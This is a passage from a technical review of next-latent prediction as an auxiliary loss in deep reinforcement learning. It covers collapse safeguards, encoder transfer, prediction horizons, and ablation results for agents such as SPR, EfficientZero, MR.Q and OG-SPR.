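None of these comparisons tests Wang and colleagues' claim that joint training prevents collapse, because all the agents had another safeguard. Fang and Stachenfeld's agents had a separating loss. Voelcker and colleagues took the target latents from a copy of the encoder that they updated only periodically.

In Wang and colleagues' own agents, the safeguard was the contrastive form of the next-latent loss. For a transition from s to s′ under action a, and another transition k from the data, the loss is essentially

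‖F(φ(s), a) − Δ‖² + max(0, 1 − ‖F(φ(sₖ), aₖ) − Δ‖²)

where F is the prediction head and Δ = φ(s′) − φ(s) is the change in the latent. If every state has the same latent, Δ is always zero. Any output close to zero then makes the first term small and the second large, and any output far from zero does the reverse. The average loss is at least 1 whatever the head does, so this loss penalises full collapse even without a value loss.

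Their successor-feature agents come closer to testing this, since they learned the maze without a contrastive term in the loss. But they also had a head that predicted the reward, and part of the target came from a separate copy of the network. The most direct evidence still comes from Hu and Xu's comparison agent, which had no stop-gradient and appears to have collapsed.

### Frozen encoders on new goals

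Wang and colleagues designed their maze study to find out which encoders help an agent learn new tasks. They trained DQN to reach one goal, either with no auxiliary loss or with one of eight:

- predicting the next latent
- predicting successor features
- predicting the reward
- reconstructing the image
- predicting the agent's coordinates
- learning values for one invented goal
- learning values for five invented goals
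- a contrastive loss that matches the latents of states three steps apart

They combined these with different activation functions and layer sizes to make 30 types of agent, and trained each type five times. They then froze the resulting 150 encoders and trained a new value network on each encoder for each of the maze's 173 possible goals.

The activation function mattered more than any auxiliary loss. Many of the standard ReLU encoders, which had 32 features, helped on goals similar to the original one but did worse than learning from scratch on dissimilar ones, and no auxiliary loss fixed this. Encoders with the fuzzy tiling activation (FTA) generally helped on both kinds of goal, even without an auxiliary loss. FTA sorts each of 32 numbers into 20 overlapping bins, which gives 640 features that are mostly zero. A larger ReLU encoder with 640 features showed the same pattern as the 32-feature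 ones, so the number of features does not explain the difference.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, successor-feature prediction was among the best auxiliary losses with FTA but among the worst with ReLU. Learning values for invented goals was best with ReLU but not with FTA, and next-latent prediction did not stand out. The only obvious trend across the losses was that reward prediction and image reconstruction were generally not useful. The result for reward prediction fits Echchahed and Castro's view that it is especially useful when rewards are not sparse.

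The difference between successor features and next latents can't be attributed to the prediction horizon, because the successor-feature loss had a weight of 1, compared with 0.001 for the next-latent loss, and only the successor-feature agents had the extra reward head. The averages for each type of agent come from 865 scores but only five encoders, so they are less certain than averages of 865 independent scores would be.

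In this maze, the auxiliary losses made little difference to how quickly agents learned the original goal, but they made the encoder more useful afterwards.

When Wang and colleagues used a linear value function, no pretrained encoder beat learning from scratch, with or without an auxiliary loss. This does not necessarily contradict the linear theory, in which good predictive features make values linear only if the features can also express the reward. Each new goal has a different reward function, and 32 features can express at most 32 independent functions of the agent's position (33 with a bias unit), far fewer than the number of goals. This limit does not explain the result for the encoders with 640 features. A likelier reason there is that the prediction head had a hidden layer, so it could easily predict the next latent even if that latent was not a linear function of the present one.

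The result therefore does not refute the theory, but it shows that ordinary training with a prediction loss does not necessarily produce the features the theory describes. Fujimoto and colleagues' experiments also suggest this, since MR.Q did much worse with a linear value head.

### Prediction horizon and changes in the environment

Fang and Stachenfeld varied the prediction horizon more systematically. They trained agents on one goal, froze the encoder, moved the goal and retrained the value network. As an auxiliary task, the agents predicted discounted sums of latents, with a discount of 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.8. All the agents learned the first goal quickly, but those with longer horizons learned the new goal faster. Their encoders also placed the four corners of the grid further apart, which suggests that predicting further ahead captures more of the overall layout.

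The loss weights again differed between horizons. In the main network, the separating loss had ten times the weight for every longer horizon that it had for one-step prediction. The weight on prediction fell as the horizon grew, and at a discount of 0.8 it was a hundredth of its one-step value. Fang and Stachenfeld report that any horizon beyond one step seemed to be enough to help, but a stronger separating loss could also produce that pattern.

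Prediction was harmful when the researchers kept the goal in place but shuffled which cells led to which. Agents using frozen encoders trained on prediction then learned more slowly than agents using encoders trained only with the separating loss. The disadvantage grew when the original training data followed the agent's own policy more closely. An encoder that reflects how states connect helps the agent reach a new goal in the same grid, but it misleads the agent when those connections change.

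### Which policy to predict

A prediction about more than one step depends on the policy the agent is assumed to follow. The linear theory favours the policy whose values the agent is estimating. Rafiee, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *What makes useful auxiliary tasks in reinforcement learning*, tested this choice with general value functions that predict parts of the observation or changes in it. They compared four policies:

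1. Choose every action at random.
2. Repeat the previous action with probability 0.9, and otherwise choose at random.
3. Follow the policy learned for the main task.
4. Act greedily to maximise the predicted signal, with a separate policy for each signal.

They pretrained an encoder on these predictions, froze it, then trained a new Q-learning network on the main task, with 30 runs per encoder. The tasks were Mountain Car, Acrobot (a two-joint swinging robot), and two grid worlds seen as images, one with a locked door and a key.

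Pretraining with almost every policy gave better results than no pretraining. When the agent predicted the observation itself, the greedy and action-repeating policies helped most in Mountain Car, and the random policy helped most in the door-and-key world. The choice of policy made little difference in the other two tasks. When the agent predicted changes in the observation, the greedy policies were best in almost every case. The main-task policy did well in the grid worlds, but it did worse than no pretraining in Acrobot.

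So the policy that the linear theory favours was often one of the less useful choices. But this result doesn't test the theory cleanly, because each policy also collected the pretraining data. A policy that heads straight for the goal visits few states. The greedy agent alternated among many policies, 12 in Mountain Car and 36 in the grid worlds, each meant to maximise a different signal. Its advantage could come from this wider coverage of states rather than from what it predicted. Separating the two effects would require training all the encoders on the same data.

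The comparison with no pretraining is also limited because the pretrained agents had hundreds of extra episodes of experience. The 30 runs seem to start from a single pretrained encoder for each auxiliary task, in which case the comparison does not show how much results vary between encoders. The results may not carry over to latent prediction, because Rafiee and colleagues predicted observations, so their targets could not collapse.

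### What useful latents have in common

Wang and colleagues also looked for properties that distinguish encoders that transfer well. One of them, dynamics awareness, measures whether states that follow one another have similar latents:

1 − (average distance from a state's latent to the next state's latent) / (average distance from a state's latent to a random state's latent)

In the two-sign problem, the dynamics awareness of a latent that encodes one sign equals that sign's eigenvalue. If the latent is m, it changes by 2 with probability 0.2, so consecutive states differ by 0.4 on average. Two random states differ by 1 on average, so the dynamics awareness is 0.6. For the distractor n, it is 0.9. A high score therefore shows that a latent changes slowly, but not that it is useful for estimating value.

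In the maze, the best encoders had medium to high dynamics awareness. Wang and colleagues then trained Rainbow on the default versions of three Atari games and froze its convolutional layers. The frozen features helped Rainbow learn other versions of the same games, with changes such as faster or heavier traffic, but their dynamics awareness was medium to low. Dynamics awareness was higher after training than in a randomly initialised network in *Freeway*, but lower in *Space Invaders* and *Breakout*.

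The researchers suggest that the difference comes from how regular the environments are. The maze walls do not move, and the cars in *Freeway* move the same way whatever the agent does. In the other two games, the agent gradually destroys the objects on the screen. They conclude that high dynamics awareness may be useful in some environments and unnecessary in others. Rainbow had no next-latent loss, so the Atari results do not show whether adding one would have helped.

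The best encoders in both settings had high complexity reduction, meaning that the estimated value changed little per unit of distance between latents. This measure is an average version of the slope K in Gelada and colleagues' bound. But making every latent ten times larger would improve the score without making the values easier to learn, so differences between activation functions on this measure may partly reflect the size of their outputs.

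These comparisons also depend on what the value loss alone teaches an encoder. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compared DQN with PPO, an agent that adjusts its policy directly and learns values only to make those adjustments less noisy. Both agents had the same encoder architecture and solved a branching maze. DQN gave similar latents to states that play the same role in the maze, such as mirror images of each other, while PPO did so for states with the same best action.

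DQN also learns from stored data, while PPO uses only fresh data, so Halvagal and colleagues added a version of Sarsa that learns values from fresh data. Its latents resembled DQN's, which suggests that the value objective caused the difference from PPO. A DQN agent therefore learns some of the structure of its environment even without an auxiliary loss. On selected Atari games, agents whose latents reflected this kind of structure also transferred better.

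Next-latent prediction could work against some of this grouping. Turning left may lead towards the goal from one state and away from it in the mirror image. If the two states shared a latent, a prediction head that receives the action could not predict both outcomes of a left turn, so the loss would push their latents apart. Action values also require some separation, because the best actions differ. Halvagal and colleagues did not train agents with auxiliary losses, so their experiments do not show whether the extra separation would help or hurt transfer.

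## Next-latent prediction in full-scale agents

Researchers have also added next-latent prediction to agents built for large benchmarks. These agents combine it with many other improvements, so a high score is weak evidence that the prediction loss helps unless researchers test the same agent without it.

### From controlling pixels to predicting latents

*Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) introduced UNREAL, an influential early agent with auxiliary tasks. It adds three tasks to A3C, an agent that learns a policy and state values from many parallel copies of the environment. None of the three predicts the next state. The first, pixel control, divides the image into a 20-by-20 grid and learns, for each cell, action values for changing that cell's pixels as much as possible. The second predicts from three frames whether the next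 reward will be positive, negative or zero. Half of its training examples contain a reward, so always predicting zero does not work. The third trains the state values again on stored experience. The targets come from pixels and rewards, so the encoder cannot make them easier to predict.

On 13 levels of Labyrinth, a three-dimensional game platform, UNREAL raised the mean score from 54 to 87 per cent of expert human performance. It reached A3C's best score in about a tenth of the steps. These figures average the best three training runs and reflect the combined effect of all three auxiliary tasks.

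A smaller test on three levels compared pixel control with simpler losses, each retuned per level. Learning to control pixel changes worked better than predicting the immediate changes, which worked better than reconstructing the image. Reconstruction sped up early learning but led to lower final scores than plain A3C. Jaderberg and colleagues suspect that it overemphasizes irrelevant parts of the image, which is also why observation prediction keeps the distractor in the two-sign problem.

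In preliminary results on one level, they also saw an improvement when an agent learned to activate its own hidden units, a task closer to latent prediction. But they noted that nobody had yet shown that learning a model of the environment works as an auxiliary task with rich visual input.

### SPR's multi-step loss

Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations*, added next-latent prediction to a version of Rainbow adapted to small amounts of data. Their agent, SPR, takes a stored sequence of observations and actions, encodes the first observation, and predicts the later latents one after another:

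ẑ₀ = φ(o₀) and ẑₖ = h(ẑₖ₋₁, aₖ₋₁)

A copy of the encoder, φ̄, encodes the real later observations. A layer g, with its own copy ḡ, then maps both sides to a smaller space, and a linear layer q turns the predicted side into the final prediction:

ŷₖ = q(g(ẑₖ)) and ȳₖ = ḡ(φ̄(oₖ))

The loss is the negative cosine similarity between prediction and target, summed over K = 5 steps:

L_SPR = −Σₖ (ŷₖ · ȳₖ)/(‖ŷₖ‖ ‖ȳₖ‖)

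The agent minimises L_value + 2L_SPR. No gradient flows into the copies. Their weights θ̄ follow the current weights θ as a moving average:

θ̄ ← τθ̄ + (1 − τ)θ

For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so SPR's loss is a squared-error loss that ignores length. Shrinking the latent from m to 0.1m no longer lowers it. A constant latent still gives the lowest possible loss, −5, so SPR also depends on the stop-gradient and the value loss to avoid this solution.

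Schwarzer and colleagues tested SPR on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows 100,000 steps per game, or just under two hours of play. In the table, a score of 0 represents random play and 1 represents expert human performance. Every agent except the last used data augmentation, which randomly shifts the images and alters their colours.

| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow with the same settings, no prediction | 0.480 | 0.346 |
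| SPR without prediction over time | 0.507 | 0.271 |
| SPR, one step | 0.570 | 0.301 |
| SPR, five steps | 0.704 | 0.415 |
| SPR without the layers g and q | 0.437 | 0.171 |
| SPR with ordinary squared error | 0.047 | 0.040 |
| SPR with gradient into the target | – | 0.278 |
| SPR without augmentation | 0.463 | 0.307 |

Prediction over five steps clearly helped, but the evidence for one-step prediction is mixed. Relative to Rainbow, one-step prediction raised the mean score but lowered the median. Schwarzer and colleagues warn that a few games determine the median, so they also measured scores relative to a DQN agent trained for 50 million steps. By that measure, one-step prediction improved both the mean and the median.

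The safeguards against collapse mattered more than the prediction horizon. With ordinary squared error, the agent scored little better than random play, which the researchers attribute to collapse. MR.Q later used ordinary squared error successfully, but its encoder also had to predict the reward, and shrinking the latents does not make that easier.

Letting the gradient into the target gave a lower median than leaving prediction out. The value loss was therefore not enough to make this version useful, although the result doesn't show whether the latents collapsed. With the stop-gradient and augmentation, the agent didn't need a slow copy of the encoder. It worked best with τ = 0, which makes the copy identical to the current encoder. BYOL, a related method for learning from images, performs very poorly at this setting. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that SPR avoids the problem because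 the value loss discourages collapse, which is a weaker form of Wang and colleagues' claim.

The layer g is also the first layer of Rainbow's value head, so the prediction loss trains part of that head as well as the encoder. In the version without g and q, the loss trained only the convolutional layers, which contain about 80,000 of the network's three to four million parameters. This may explain why that version did worse than Rainbow.

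### EfficientZero and Atari 100k today

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, which adds a latent consistency loss to the planning agent MuZero. The loss trains the model's predicted latent to match the encoder's latent for the real next observation. MuZero's reward and value losses also train the predicted latents, which helps protect against collapse.

EfficientZero adds a consistency loss and two other components to MuZero, and the researchers tested removing each one separately. Without the consistency loss, results were much worse in every game tested. Removing only the loss's data augmentation made little difference, which suggests that the benefit came from matching latents. But EfficientZero also uses its predicted latents to choose actions, so the drop could come from worse planning as well as a worse encoder.

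More recently, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared four agents in *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control*. Their own agent, OG-SPR, predicts both latents and observations. The interquartile mean in the table is the average of the middle half of the scores.

| Agent | Mean | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|
| SPR | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| MR.Q | 0.90 | 0.40 |
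| An observation-predicting agent | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| OG-SPR | 0.81 | 0.42 |

The newer agents have higher mean scores but do no better in the middle half of games, so their gains come mainly from large scores in a few games. The comparison does not show the best score on the benchmark because it leaves out EfficientZero and *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), a later paper from Schwarzer's group.

### One set of hyperparameters for many benchmarks

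Rainbow's settings suit Atari but work poorly for controlling robots. Fujimoto and others developed two agents that brought latent prediction to continuous control. TD7, from 2023, learns features of states and actions by predicting the next state's latent, and is designed for tasks where the agent observes a short list of state variables. MR.Q, from 2025, also handles images and discrete actions, with one set of hyperparameters for all its benchmarks. It uses a slowly changing target encoder and a reward head as safeguards.

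When Liu and colleagues reran MR.Q on 28 control tasks with image input, its mean return was 599 out of 1,000 after 500,000 steps. DreamerV3, which trains on simulated experience from a learned model, scored 536, and TD-MPC2, which uses a learned model to plan, scored 485. DrQ-v2, which relies on data augmentation and has no latent prediction, scored 510. MR.Q did best without planning, but the agents differ in too many ways to attribute its lead to the prediction loss.

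*Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* compares TD7 with ULD, an agent with the same encoder losses as MR.Q, and the results also show how specialised TD7 is. On five locomotion tasks from the Gym benchmark, TD7 scored 1.57 times as much as an older agent, TD3, and ULD scored 1.46 times as much. But on 28 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, again with state variables as input, TD7's mean return was 566 and ULD's was 835.

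The ULD results should be read with caution because the paper reports conflicting Atari scores. The summary table puts the standard agent PPO close to ULD, at 0.82 against 0.94, while the detailed results put PPO below random play, at −0.09 against 2.54 for ULD. The paper also does not ablate the prediction loss, so even correct scores would not show how much prediction contributed.

### Adding next-observation prediction

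OG-SPR provides a more direct test. Liu and colleagues started from MR.Q's design but let the value loss train the encoder too. They trained the agent to predict its latents over the next five steps, the next image, and the sum of rewards over the next few steps. The latent targets come from a periodically updated copy of the network, and the image and reward targets also help prevent collapse.

They also added a linear layer, which they call an adapter, after each of the two encoders. The first adapter produces the state's latent. The second converts the features of a state and action into a prediction of the next latent, so those features don't have to match the latent themselves. The table shows the effect of removing each part on the 28 image-based tasks, with five runs per task. The last column expresses each task's return relative to DrQ-v2's before averaging.

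| Version | Mean return | Interquartile mean | Mean relative to DrQ-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full OG-SPR | 626 | 730 | 5.05 |
| No next-observation prediction | 615 | 712 | 4.29 |
| No latent prediction | 608 | 704 | 2.62 |
| No short-term reward prediction | 613 | 706 | 4.60 |
| No adapters | 597 | 676 | 3.73 |

Of the three auxiliary losses, latent prediction made the most difference, although removing it lowered mean return by only 18 points. The larger effect in the last column comes from tasks that are hard for DrQ-v2. On one of them, making a simulated humanoid walk, DrQ-v2 scored 2 and OG-SPR scored 15. Both scores are failures on a scale of 1,000, but their ratio is large. Longer training gives better evidence for the complete agent. After 2 million steps, OG-SPR scored 316 on this task, compared with 48 for MR.Q and 54 for the observation-predicting agent. Liu and colleagues chose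 the weight of the latent loss using two of the 28 tasks, so the benchmark is not entirely independent of their tuning.

Without the adapters, the agent had a lower mean return than the version with no latent prediction, but a higher mean relative to DrQ-v2. Direct latent prediction seems to have helped on some difficult tasks and made results worse elsewhere. Liu and colleagues suggest that it restricts the shared features too much.

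They also froze the encoders and trained linear heads to recover the robot's physical state. Agents with latent prediction alone tended to encode the present state more accurately, while agents with observation prediction alone generally predicted the next state more accurately. The heads recovered the present state about as well from the full agent's latents as from those of the agent with latent prediction alone. The full agent's accuracy on the next state often fell between that of the other two. This is a reason to combine the losses, although removing observation prediction lowered mean return by only 11 points.

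### Learning from fresh data

Most of these agents reuse old experience many times. REPPO, introduced in *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization*, instead trains on a batch of data from its latest policy and then discards the batch. REPPO predicts the features of the next state-action pair, a policy-dependent target that MR.Q avoids. Because the policy that collected the batch also chose the next actions, the target stays close to the current policy.

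REPPO calculates the target features when it collects the data, then keeps them fixed for all 512 updates on the batch. This works like a stop-gradient combined with a target network that changes only between batches. The earlier finding that the benefit is greater with less data comes from comparing average results on simulated control tasks with batches of 131,072 and 32,768 transitions.

The loss's effect varied widely between environments, which is not visible in the averages. It was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others. The researchers suspect that it preserves information when rewards are uninformative, but interferes with learning when rewards already provide a good training signal. This fits the earlier analysis of joint training with absent or small rewards. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, and they advise users to check whether the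 loss helps on their own task.

Streaming agents go further and discard each transition after a single update. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (Nilaksh, Clavaud et al., 2026) added SPR's five-step loss to three such agents. The loss required storing only a few recent observations. The table gives interquartile mean scores on 26 Atari games after 40 million frames, again with expert human performance at 1.

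| Base agent | No prediction | With SPR's loss | With SPR's loss and gradient corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRC(λ) | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Stream Q(λ) | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Streaming DQN | 0.12 | 0.22 | – |

The prediction loss hurt Stream Q(λ) until the researchers corrected its gradients. Successive frames are similar, so their gradients often repeat one another. The first correction therefore subtracts the part of each prediction gradient that lies along the running average of earlier ones, but it did not help Stream Q(λ) on its own. The second correction subtracts the part that lies along the value update. With both corrections, the agent scored higher than it did without prediction.

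The value and prediction updates often pointed in opposing directions in Stream Q(λ), but were almost at right angles in QRC(λ). The second correction removes less of the prediction gradient than Du and colleagues' rule, because it keeps the part that does not affect the value update.

### Rival explanations of the gains

Data augmentation is the best-tested alternative explanation. Schwarzer and colleagues note that later experiments on CURL, an agent with a contrastive auxiliary loss, indicated that most of its benefit came from augmentation. Their own comparison with Rainbow avoids this problem because both agents use augmentation.

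Comparing SPR only with DrQ, the best earlier agent, would overstate the effect of the SPR loss. SPR's median score was 55 per cent higher than DrQ's, but only 20 per cent higher than that of Rainbow with SPR's settings. Of the 0.147 increase in the median over DrQ, 0.069 came from the SPR loss and the rest from other differences between the agents. The loss accounts for a larger share of the increase in the mean, 0.224 out of 0.347.

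Augmentation might still help through the prediction loss, since SPR augments the present and future images independently, which trains its latents to ignore the changes. The version without prediction over time keeps this training, but it raised Rainbow's mean score by only 0.027. In the streaming experiments, QRC(λ) with SPR's loss had a mean score of 1.13 with augmentation and 1.06 with a slow target encoder instead.

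The gain might also come from network size, because auxiliary tasks need additional parameters, as Echchahed and Castro point out. Most of SPR's extra layers are used only for the prediction loss, not to calculate action values. The version with ordinary squared error had the same layers and failed, so extra parameters alone did not produce the gain. Liu and colleagues' ablations also kept the encoder and value network the same while removing losses. A stricter test would vary the size of the encoder with and without prediction, since prediction might help a larger encoder less.

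SPR and the controlled Rainbow also both make two updates per environment step, whereas the earlier version of Rainbow that SPR builds on makes one. The streaming agents show that prediction can help even when the agent trains on each transition only once. Storing data doesn't explain that gain either, because giving streaming DQN a replay buffer of five transitions raised its interquartile mean score only from 0.12 to 0.13, compared with 0.22 with SPR's loss.

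It is harder to rule out that the loss acts mainly as a regulariser, stabilising value learning without teaching the encoder anything useful about transitions. The best evidence against this is that predicting further ahead worked better, both in SPR and in the streaming agents. But the loss is a sum over steps, so a longer horizon also gives the auxiliary task more weight. In the streaming experiments, five-step prediction with a weight of 0.5 per step (2.5 in total) had a mean score of 1.18, while one-step prediction with a weight of 2 scored 0.82. The total weights are similar, so the longer horizon itself seems to have helped, though with only five runs per game the size of the difference is uncertain.

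Nilaksh and colleagues also measured effective rank, an estimate of how many dimensions the latents use. With SPR's loss and the gradient corrections, it rose from 43 to 1,257 in QRC(λ) and from 466 to 913 in Stream Q(λ). A regulariser that prevents collapse would have this effect. In streaming DQN, however, SPR's loss nearly doubled the score while effective rank rose only from 519 to 527. More varied features therefore cannot explain all the gains.

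Stabilisation probably explains part of these gains. REPPO's prediction loss became more important when the agent had less data, and so did its layer normalisation, a standard way to stabilise a network. QRC(λ) barely learned on Atari without prediction, so its very large improvement there may come mostly from getting a failing agent to learn at all. On MinAtar, where QRC(λ) already learned well with the same hyperparameters, adding SPR's loss raised its mean return by 10 per cent, from 42.5 to 46.7.
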